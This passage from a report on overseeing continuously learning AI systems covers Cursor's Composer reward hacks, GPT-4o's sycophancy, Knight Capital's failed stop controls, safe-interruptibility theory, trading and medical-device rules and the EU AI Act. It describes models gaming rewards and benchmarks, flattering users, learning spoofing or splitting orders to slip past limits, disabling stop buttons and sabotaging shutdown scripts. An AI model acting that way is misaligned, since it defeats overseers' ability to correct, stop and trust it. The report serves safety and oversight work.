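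A better reward would depend on whether the answer helps. Suppose a question costs the user c in time and patience, and the answer raises the chance of success from p to p′. Asking is worthwhile when

2(p′ − p) > c.

With c = 0.2, a question that raises the chance of success from 50% to 90% is worth asking, because the gain of 0.8 is greater than c. If the task is clear but difficult and the answer raises the chance only from 30% to 35%, the gain is 0.1, so Composer should make the edit without asking. Under the faulty reward, it would still ask in the second case, because a question scores 0 and the edit has an expected score of −0.4.

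Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive "never reverses", so however rarely Composer edited, the reward gave it no reason to edit more. They expected the editing rate to fall steeply if nobody stepped in. They were monitoring the percentage of responses with edits, so they noticed the decline and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. They haven't published the new formula.

The other measures could have looked fine during this decline. Suppose Composer edits for 800 of 1,000 requests and users keep 600 of the edits, or 75%. If it later edits for only 500 requests and users keep 450, the share rises to 90% even though users get less done. The editing rate was useful because it measured the behaviour itself and did not depend on the reward. A person still had to interpret it, since a small decline might have meant that Composer was learning to ask good questions.

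Cursor has since built tests for both kinds of mistake. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one test suite of ambiguous requests and another of questions that the model should answer without editing code. Robinson mentions tests of when the agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust a user who has already confirmed a decision.

### Why training finds the errors

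Both hacks follow from a general feature of learning from a measured reward. The reward for any behaviour can be written as

R = U + E,

where U is the behaviour's real value to the operator and E is the error in measuring it. For a broken tool call, U was −1, because the user's task had failed, and R was 0, so E was +1. For an honest attempt, E was 0. The learner receives only R. It can earn more by doing better work, which raises U, or by moving towards behaviour with a larger E. When a task is hard and the model is already doing about as well as it can, the second option is often easier.

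This gets worse as the learner tries more behaviours, even when the scoring errors are random. Suppose many behaviours are equally useful, but the reward software scores each one wrong by its own fixed amount, and these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the learner settles on the highest-scoring of 100 behaviours, that behaviour is overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 behaviours, the average is about 3.9. More data won't remove these errors, because the software repeats them every time it scores the same behaviour.

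The policy with the highest reward can therefore be unacceptable even if the company has thought of every requirement. The salt trial's team knew its reward was only a stand-in for its goal. Cursor wanted working code and believed it was rewarding that, but the rule for discarding data and the scoring of edits each contained an error. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can exploit any step between the user's action and the final reward.

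Cursor usually responds by adding another term to the reward. While training Composer 2, the team saw the model put long passages of reasoning into code comments and start to use only the command-line terminal. Cursor says it adds reward terms to correct such behaviour when it emerges. It also penalises the model for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. Somebody has to notice the behaviour before it can be corrected, and the new terms can have errors of their own.

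### Testing each version

Cursor's pre-release tests are meant to catch what the reward misses. The main suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers. In the version used for Composer 2, the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer than in those benchmarks. During training, Cursor runs the tests on a fixed copy of its production software so that other changes to the product don't affect the comparison.

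CursorBench might not have exposed the broken calls, because Composer made them on tasks it would probably have failed anyway. If it had a 5% chance of solving each of 100 such tasks, giving up on all of them would mean about five fewer successes, which might look like noise. The extra questions would be easier to detect if the suite had no user to answer them, because a task that ended in a question would then count as a failure.

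A model can also cheat on the tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that 63% of one leading model's successes on a public benchmark came from retrieving the known fix instead of working it out. Robinson describes agents searching a project's history for the answer or finding copies of the benchmark online. Cursor now removes the history and restricts internet access when it runs public benchmarks, and it keeps the code behind CursorBench out of its training data. Composer 2.5 found subtler shortcuts in training tasks that required it to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these cases with agentic monitoring tools.

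Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that live experiments catch output that an automatic grader rates as good but that works badly for developers. The company tracks several measures and looks for them to move together instead of optimising one. These experiments need time and users, so not much of this work can be completed before a release on a five-hour cycle.

Cursor has published less about its safeguards than Microsoft has about SOL or the Oralytics team has about its trial. It hasn't said how large a drop in a test score blocks a release, so outsiders can't judge whether small losses could accumulate over many releases. It also hasn't said what would trigger a rollback, how often a new version fails the tests, how long it keeps old checkpoints or what its decision logs contain. The company may have good answers to all of these questions.

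### Do real users keep the model honest?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that users also make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will notice. In their view, if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model", and each attempted hack amounts to a bug report.

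The first part of this argument is reasonable. A programmer whose request ends in a broken call or a needless question is likely to complain, try again or switch to another model, and a simulated environment produces none of these signals. But the claim about a better model depends on the condition in its "if" clause. Real users received the broken tool calls, but the model still gained from those calls because the software discarded the users' reactions. In the second case, users' annoyance at too many questions evidently had too little effect on the reward. Cursor's engineers found that problem by watching a separate measure.

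Users also can't report problems they haven't noticed. Someone may keep an edit for months before finding a security flaw in it, long after the model was rewarded for that edit. Other users give no feedback at all. ZenML, a software company, summarises a discussion in which Cursor's team noted that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come only from people who choose to give them, and referred to a problem OpenAI had had with such ratings. The team also considered tracking whether code stays in place, whether users switch models and whether they leave the product.

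### The GPT-4o update

That problem arose in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as one of a series of periodic updates, each trained and tested before release, so GPT-4o was not learning continuously. But users' reactions had become part of the reward, as they had at Cursor.

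The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Simple numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward has weight w and the ratings have weight 1 − w, the honest answer wins as long as

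0.3w > 0.4(1 − w),

or w is above about 0.57. Now suppose w starts at 0.8 and two separate changes each lower it by 0.15. Either change alone leaves it at 0.65, and the honest answer still wins. Both together lower it to 0.5, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. A team that tested the changes one at a time would see no problem.

Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of behaviour found nothing wrong, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to train the update. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would do well in training and in the A/B tests.

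Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who test each new model by talking to it, felt that the updated model's behaviour was slightly off. They had been more concerned with changes in tone than with sycophancy, and they had no measurement to weigh against the good results. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

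This incident partly contradicts Cursor's argument and partly supports it. Real users did not make the hack harder to get away with during training or testing, because their approval rewarded it. But within days of the release, wider use exposed what OpenAI's tests had missed. Users helped more by making complaints that people could read and interpret than by providing reward.

Cursor has an advantage over OpenAI here because it can measure whether an edit stays in the project. This is a firmer measure than approval, since flattery won't make a program run. But Cursor's speed would be a disadvantage if a similar problem occurred. OpenAI had two full days after the release to study a single model, while a five-hour cycle could produce nine or ten versions in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the last.

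OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and an early trial with volunteers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This may well help, but users can also stay satisfied for a long time with a model that tells them what they want to hear.

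An error in a reward can outlast the model that first learned from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts a later case at OpenAI, where a reward meant to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI used some of those answers to train new models, which picked up the habit. Cursor could face a similar problem, because Robinson describes smaller models made from Composer 2.5 that judge test results and provide rewards for its successors. If one of these smaller models had inherited a fault from Composer 2.5, restoring an earlier version of Composer would not fix the smaller model.

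## Trading systems: kill switches, and what stopping does to a learner

An automated trading system can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, so firms have to be able to stop one much faster than OpenAI replaced its flattering chatbot with the previous version, which took about a day. Financial regulators have written detailed rules for doing this.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

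On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US broker, flooded the stock market with unwanted orders. Although the software did not learn, the case matters for learning agents because Knight had no quick way to stop it, and the incident has shaped how engineers and regulators design stop controls.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody retested the feature. In July 2012, Knight introduced new code that reused the flag (a marker on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied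 the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth.

Flagged orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it could not detect that the original ones were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with unintended positions of $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold short. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges (SEC, 2013).

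Several controls that Knight lacked could have limited the damage. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Its unmatched trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block new orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block might have stopped the trading almost immediately. The limit also had to apply to the gross position of $6.65 billion, because the purchases and short sales nearly cancelled out, leaving a net position of only about $0.35 billion.

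Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The engineers had no instructions about when to disconnect from the market, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the orders kept going out.

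The engineers made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The old software had become unsafe because its inputs had changed, and an earlier version of a learning agent can become unsafe for the same reason when engineers restore it.

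### What the trading rules require

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which was less than two years old. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets similar but more detailed requirements for firms that use trading algorithms.

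| | SEC Rule 15c3-5 | EU Regulation 2017/589 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits before each trade | Controls designed to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or look like duplicates | Limits on price, value, volume and number of messages, plus a limit on repeated executions |
| Stopping | No kill switch by name | Power to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
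| Testing | A review of the controls at least once a year | Tests before release and after substantial changes, in an environment separate from live trading, plus annual stress tests |
| People | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | Enough staff who understand the algorithms, and risk staff with the authority to challenge traders |

The EU's limit on repeated executions addresses the kind of loop that ruined Knight. After a set number of repetitions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated employee re-enables it. The stress tests use twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months, which would expose a monitoring screen that lags in heavy trading.

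Firms must also generate alerts within five seconds of a problem. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would grow by another $12 million in that time, so alerts can't replace automatic blocks. Alerts are more useful for behaviour that a simple limit doesn't cover.

The EU regulation requires a designated person to authorise each substantial update and the firm to record who made each material change, when, and who approved it. These rules are straightforward to apply when a programmer changes a line of code, but if an agent updates itself every few seconds, the firm first has to decide which changes count as substantial or material.

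### What regulators say about learning

The most specific guidance on that question is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026 by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. It is not binding, but it tells firms and national supervisors how to interpret the rules. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm could guard against this by comparing the current policy with a fixed reference as well as with the previous version, as in the tests for gradual drift described earlier.

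ESMA also asks firms to take account of trading signals from reinforcement learning when they set pre-trade limits. A "hard block" is a limit that traders can't override on their own or get around by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. If an algorithm splits an order, the firm should check the running total of the smaller orders against the original. This check matters even more for a learning agent, because an agent that earns nothing from a blocked order can discover by trial and error that smaller orders get through.

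Industry practitioners are less worried about learning itself. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), from a standards body whose members include trading firms, says existing rules already cover most of the risks. It reports that market-facing AI runs under human supervision, with independent controls outside the AI, and that full autonomy is not yet seen in practice. This account comes from discussions with firms that use the technology, so it is good evidence of how they think their systems work but weaker evidence of how well the controls would work when needed.

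FMSB describes a hypothetical case that would test those controls. Two firms each use a reinforcement-learning agent to quote prices for corporate bonds, and both agents keep learning from their own trades. Both agents might withdraw from the market at once. One might also treat a price movement it caused as a signal to trade more, which moves the price further. Or an agent might learn a form of spoofing, which is illegal, because placing large orders and quickly canceling them improves its chance of trading on the other side of the market.

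If an agent buying 10,000 shares places fake sell orders that lower the price by one cent, it saves $100. Unless its reward function penalises this practice, known as spoofing, a policy that spoofs will score higher than one that doesn't. Every order could still pass the checks on price and size, so FMSB recommends separate controls to detect prohibited patterns of behaviour.

The Bank of England's April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that AI-based strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns* quotes the same report on a more troubling possibility, that models might learn that market stress raises their profits and act to make it more likely. Here again, the policy with the highest reward would be unacceptable to any regulator.

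Supervisors have so far spent more time checking ordinary controls. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, looked at ten trading firms and found that all had adequate pre-trade controls, though some firms' simulations lacked sophistication. It does not treat learning algorithms separately. Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, concedes in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that current frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She doubts that a person can realistically approve every action, and suggests exploring switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market.

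### Who can stop it, and how

Designers of a kill switch must decide who or what can trip it. Automatic triggers are fast, but people can notice problems that no threshold covers. It makes sense to use both, and to let more people stop a system than restart it. A false stop costs money, but usually far less than a late one. At Knight's rate of loss, stopping one minute earlier would have saved enough to cover 500 false stops at $20,000 each. The case for stopping early is weaker if many firms use similar triggers, because they might all stop trading during the same price fall and leave the market with few buyers.

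The switch also has to work without relying on the agent. A stop command sent to the agent is useless if the agent has frozen or is too busy to process it. Microsoft's SOL has a CleanUp function that works even after an agent has crashed. In trading, the natural place for the switch is a separate server through which every order must pass. The FCA found that many firms already put their limits there. If another company supplies the algorithm, ESMA expects the trading firm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A learning agent also shouldn't have any action that can reach the switch or change its settings, because the agent may eventually try that action while exploring.

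The EU rule requires firms to be able to cancel some or all of their orders and to know which algorithm sent each one. A firm that can't tell which agent is faulty might have to shut down everything. Knight's staff had this difficulty because the account they were watching mixed trades from several sources.

When a kill switch stops a learning agent's orders, engineers should normally stop its learning as well. Otherwise, the agent may treat the loss of income during the shutdown as a result of its last few actions. Logging should continue, because investigators will need the records.

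The hardest choice is often which safe state to leave the system in after a stop. Suppose an agent has bought 50,000 shares at $40 and placed an order to sell them. The kill switch cancels the sell order, so the firm still holds $2 million of shares and has no plan for selling them. If the price then falls by 3%, the firm loses $60,000 even though the agent has stopped. Selling everything at once could push the price down further. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage open positions and to shut down without disrupting the market.

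A fallback policy might refuse to open new positions and sell the shares it holds at 1,000 a minute, which would take 50 minutes. It might instead buy a contract that gains value when the shares fall. Either plan needs testing in advance, including in bad markets, when someone is most likely to use it. Cooling plants also need a fallback, because switching off the equipment is dangerous. When operators leave AI control, a conventional controller has to take over.

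### Restoring more than the weights

Once the agent has stopped, the obvious repair is to load an earlier checkpoint, which engineers often think of as restoring a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. Restoring only the weights can leave a fault in place, because a learning agent also keeps other information that affects what it will do next, and any of it could contain the fault.

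| What the agent keeps | How the fault can return |
|---|---|
| Stored experience | The agent trains on records from the faulty period and relearns the mistake |
| Reward statistics | A distorted average makes good results look bad, or bad ones good |
| Exploration records | The agent stays too sure about actions it tried during the fault |
| Optimiser state | Recent bad updates keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction for a while |
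| Written memory | A language-model agent rereads a bad lesson and follows it again |
| Rewards not yet received | Results of faulty decisions arrive after the rollback |

Stored experience is the most obvious danger. Suppose buying a certain stock really earns −1 on average, but a broken price feed recorded some purchases as earning +100. If 5% of the stored purchases have the false figure, their average reward is

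0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 100 = 4.05.

The restored policy may avoid the stock at first, but it will learn to buy again as it trains on these records. In the salt trial, the algorithm refits its model to all the data collected so far, so restoring an old policy would help only until the next refit.

Reward statistics are easier to overlook. Many training programs subtract a running average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the average is normally 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so a good trade with a reward of 3 scores (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If a burst of false profits raises the average to 5 and the standard deviation to 10, the same trade scores (3 − 5) / 10 = −0.2. Training then makes the agent less likely to repeat that trade, even though the weights came from a healthy checkpoint and the new data are correct.

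A checkpoint therefore needs to contain all of this state, saved at the same moment. It also has to predate the contamination, which can begin well before anyone notices it. Engineers can then retrain from that checkpoint using only the clean part of the decision log. They should archive the bad records, since these may be the only evidence of what went wrong. If they can't tell the good records from the bad, the safest choice is to run the old policy with learning switched off.

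Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo the faulty agent's effects on the market. The firm still holds the positions the agent acquired, and other traders may have changed their behaviour in response. The restored policy may never have encountered such a situation. The EU regulation's controls for new algorithms also suit a restart. Under them, the firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments traded, the size of orders and positions, and the number of markets used. Some firms in the FCA's review began with small pilot trades, which would also be a sensible way to bring back a restored agent.

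### What a learner makes of being stopped

A correct record of an interruption can also mislead the agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or bring in boxes from outside. The outdoor work is more valuable, but on rainy days a person has to stop the robot and carry it back inside.

Suppose outdoor work earns 1.0 and indoor work earns 0.6, but half of the outdoor runs are stopped and earn nothing. A naive learner that averages its rewards values outdoor work at

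0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

and stays indoors. The operator wanted to keep the robot dry and has accidentally taught it to avoid its most important job.

Worse, the robot might also learn to disable the stop button. If it can do so for a penalty of 0.1, going outside with the button disabled yields a reward of 0.9, which is more than either alternative. The robot only has to try disabling the button a few times and record the reward, which requires no desire to survive or understanding of the button.

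Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, so that it is not a feature of the task to be learned. Let π be the agent's own policy and π_stop the behaviour the operator imposes, such as going back inside. The policy that controls the robot is

(1 − θI) π + θI π_stop,

where I is the probability that the operator calls for an interruption in the current situation and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted. An agent that meets this definition learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

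### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning, the method that Microsoft's SmartOverclock uses, already satisfies the definition under the right conditions. Divide the outdoor job into two steps. The robot first goes outside, and then it either carries a box, which earns 1.0, or returns empty-handed, which earns 0. An interruption forces it to return. Q-learning values going outside by the best action available next. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, that value is

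max(1.0, 0) = 1.0.

This is higher than the 0.6 for indoor work, so the robot keeps going out. Interruptions give it less practice at carrying boxes, but they don't lower its estimate of what carrying a box is worth.

Sarsa is a similar method that values a step by the action that actually comes next. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a′ is the next action and the other symbols mean the same as in Q-learning. Because half of the next actions are forced returns, the value of going outside settles around 0.5, and the robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has made the robot do something else. Once the robot has learned to prefer carrying a box, its own policy will nearly always choose that, and the value rises close to 1.0.

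Lyft's matcher could have a version of Sarsa's problem, because it learns what drivers earn under the current policy. If engineers suspended matching downtown for an hour, the drivers waiting there would earn nothing, and the system would lower its estimate of the value of being downtown.

Even Q-learning depends on accurate records of the actions executed. If the software logs a stopped run as "carried a box, earned 0", the value of carrying a box falls to 0.5 and the bias reappears. The software has to log the executed action as a forced return.

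A contextual bandit has no second step, so its designers might leave the stopped runs out of the data. This works in the rain example because the weather has nothing to do with how well the robot would have done if it had stayed dry. It fails if the operator stops the runs that are going badly. Suppose half of the outdoor runs earn 1.0 and the other half would have broken something and earned −1.0, but the operator stops them in time. The remaining runs average 1.0, although the average without interruptions would be 0.

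### What the proof assumes

The proof for Q-learning assumes a world with a finite number of states and actions, rules that don't change, and rewards within fixed bounds. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other eventually. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, and its learning steps must shrink at a suitable rate.

An agent can't try everything if the switch that stops it always works. If the operator stops the robot every time it rains, and the robot can tell that it is raining, it never learns what reward it would get for carrying a box in the rain. This is why Orseau and Armstrong let θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, rise towards 1 instead of starting there. For example, on the nth visit to a state, the system might ignore an interruption with probability 1/√n and explore with probability 1/√n. The chance of both is 1/n. Since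 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent keeps getting chances to learn.

On that schedule, the robot would still ignore one stop in ten after 100 visits, and no trading firm could use such a switch. A firm whose switch always works can get some of the missing experience from a simulation, but then it depends on the simulation being accurate.

Most agents in production break other assumptions too, because they use approximations that spread each update to many similar situations, and they operate in a changing world. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so an agent could learn to avoid interruptions for months before correcting itself. And many current systems don't use Q-learning. Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that policy-gradient methods, the family Cursor uses for Tab, share Sarsa's problem unless modified.

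### Is indifference enough?

A safely interruptible agent is indifferent to the switch, so it has no reason to protect the switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues say an agent should also repair its safety measures if they break, or at least tell its operators. A robot that is only indifferent could damage the cable to its stop button by driving over it on the way to a box. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the switch out of the agent's reach.

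Indifference also prevents the agent from learning anything useful from a stop. If the robot goes outside every day and a person carries it back half the time, the warehouse gets 0.5 per run, compared with 0.6 if the robot stays indoors. An operator who expects the rain to continue might reasonably prefer the indoor policy. Avoiding an interruption can be a fault or a sensible adaptation, depending on why the operator stopped the agent, and the algorithm isn't given that reason.

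A trading firm would want its agent to learn from a stop for spoofing but not from one for routine maintenance. Penalising every stop would teach this poorly, because the agent could avoid the penalty by making its spoofing harder to detect. It is better to penalise the spoofing itself wherever reviewers find it in the log, whether or not anyone stopped the agent at the time. This only reduces the problem, because undetected spoofing is still profitable.

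Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed what common learning algorithms learn when a supervisor changes their actions. Some ignore the changes, while others try, to varying degrees, to avoid changes that reduce their reward. A team that picks an algorithm only for speed or accuracy may therefore be choosing, without realising it, how its agent will respond to a kill switch. ESMA expects firms to count how often their trading limits are triggered, and this count could help reveal what an agent has learned. A sudden drop might mean that the agent is trading more safely or that it has found a way around the limits.

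Interruptions are harder to handle when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that agents can learn from one another's interruptions. Suppose the first firm in FMSB's bond market stops its agent whenever prices swing sharply. The second firm's agent would face less competition at those times and might learn to charge more, or even to favour the conditions that cause the swings. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners can avoid such effects if they can detect interruptions and discard the affected data. This is practical inside one company, but rival firms have little reason to tell each other when their agents are down.

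*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tries to give the agent an incentive to accept being stopped. Suppose an agent believes that a trade has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its operator and a 30% chance of costing 20. If it acts alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it first lets a well-informed operator veto the trade, it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the operator blocks the bad cases. The incentive lasts only while the agent is uncertain about what the operator wants. An agent that keeps learning may become more certain, and if it is confidently wrong, it will expect no benefit from waiting for a veto. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that the incentive can also disappear when the designers have made a mistake in the agent's model of its reward.

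These proofs don't cover a form of the problem that has appeared in language models. In tests published in 2025, Palisade Research found that some models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. The models had not learned to do this from interruptions during the test, so changing how an agent records its interruptions would not have prevented the sabotage, but a switch outside the models' reach would still have shut them down.

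Planned stops need different treatment from emergencies. Orseau and Armstrong suggest later work on agents that take scheduled interruptions into account and prepare for them. A trading agent that ignored the end of the day would hold the same positions at the close as at noon, while its operator might want it to sell most of them first. The firm can give the agent the closing time as an input and reward it for ending the day with small positions. It can keep emergency stops out of the data the agent learns from and have a separate fallback policy ready to manage any positions left open.

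## US device rules and the EU AI Act: approving a system that will change

Trading firms mostly approve their own algorithms, but a medical device company usually needs approval from a regulator or an outside assessor before it can sell a device. The approval covers the device as examined, so the company normally has to apply again if it later changes the software in a way that could affect safety. A learning agent that updates its policy every week could require 52 applications a year.

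US and EU law contain similar exceptions. Before the device goes on sale, the company describes the changes it expects, and the reviewers assess those changes along with the device.

### The American change control plan

In December 2022, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device, under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The device must be safe and effective without those changes, so a company can't sell an unfinished product and promise that learning will fix it.

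Many US devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a plan for future changes, a company must compare its new device with the predicate as it was before those changes. This makes it harder for small losses to build up, as they could if each new device were compared with the latest version of the last one. The FDA explains in its December 2024 guidance that a changed version can become a predicate only after it passes a later review.

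The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the three parts that the 2024 text described in detail.

The first part describes the modifications, which the FDA wants to be few, specific and testable by the company. The company might retrain the model to improve performance, add another source of the same input, such as a different brand of camera, or tune the device for a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The modifications must stay within the device's intended use.

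The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The company sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous version. The simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon described earlier support using both comparisons, because each misses a kind of decline that the other can catch. If a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the company records the failure and doesn't release it.

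The third part, the impact assessment, compares the benefits and risks of each change, then covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

Companies have to follow the plan closely. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes a change that its plan describes, but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer then needs a new submission. A company that departs from its plan can face seizure of its devices or a court injunction.

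### Automatic and local updates

Under the 2024 text, a plan can include updates that software installs without human review, and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The company must specify which kind it wants, what local conditions justify a difference, and how often updates will happen, from once a year or less to continuously.

The FDA suggests that companies set guardrails on the range of automatic updates. A company needs to limit the total change as well as each step, because an agent that may raise a dose by 10% a week could bring it to 2.6 times the original after ten weeks.

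The FDA has promoted predetermined change control plans partly because they would let devices adapt to local conditions faster. But it has published little evidence that anyone uses them for continuous learning. In all six examples in the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer makes the change and tests it before release. At a webinar in January 2025, transcribed as the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), staff confirmed that the guidance applies to devices that learn continuously and urged companies to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying. Staff did not name any authorised device that learns continuously, so it is unclear whether one exists.

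The number of devices with plans is also uncertain. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Implementation Guide* reports limited adoption in one analyst's sample but gives no rate for all devices. Other countries may follow the US approach. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could introduce such plans.

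### Which systems count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers far more than medicine, but its strictest rules for AI systems in use apply only to those it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, as many medical devices do. It can also qualify because its use is on a separate list, which includes hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure.

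Most of the agents in the earlier cases would probably not qualify. Code-suggestion programs, news recommenders and trading algorithms aren't on the list. A cooling controller would count only if it were a safety component of critical infrastructure. Ride matching is harder to classify because the list includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A matcher that considered only drivers' locations might fall outside it, while one that favoured drivers with a good acceptance record would probably fall inside.

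The high-risk rules don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date applies to medical devices. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the amendments also contain a relief mechanism for particular sectors, so the obligations for medical devices could still change.

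Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard for AI systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A company designing its logs now therefore has no harmonised standard to follow.

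### What the AI Act requires of a learning agent

Six articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most here:

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it works |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure |
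| 15 | If the system keeps learning, its developers eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 43 | A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned at the first assessment don't count as substantial |
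| 72 | The provider collects and analyses data on performance throughout the system's life, to check that it still complies |

Article 43 of the AI Act is the EU's counterpart to the American plan. Providers of systems that continue to learn have to describe the planned changes in the technical documentation. The Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA's guidance does about how to describe a change or prove that it is safe.

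Article 15's rule on learning systems covers feedback loops like the one in the policing example. It does not directly cover faulty rewards, such as the one that led Cursor's Composer to make broken tool calls, but the Act's general requirements for accuracy and risk management might.

The stop requirement in Article 14 resembles the kill-switch rules for trading, but it applies to systems as different as exam-grading software and medical devices. It leaves the provider to work out what a safe state is.

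### An insulin adviser that updates weekly

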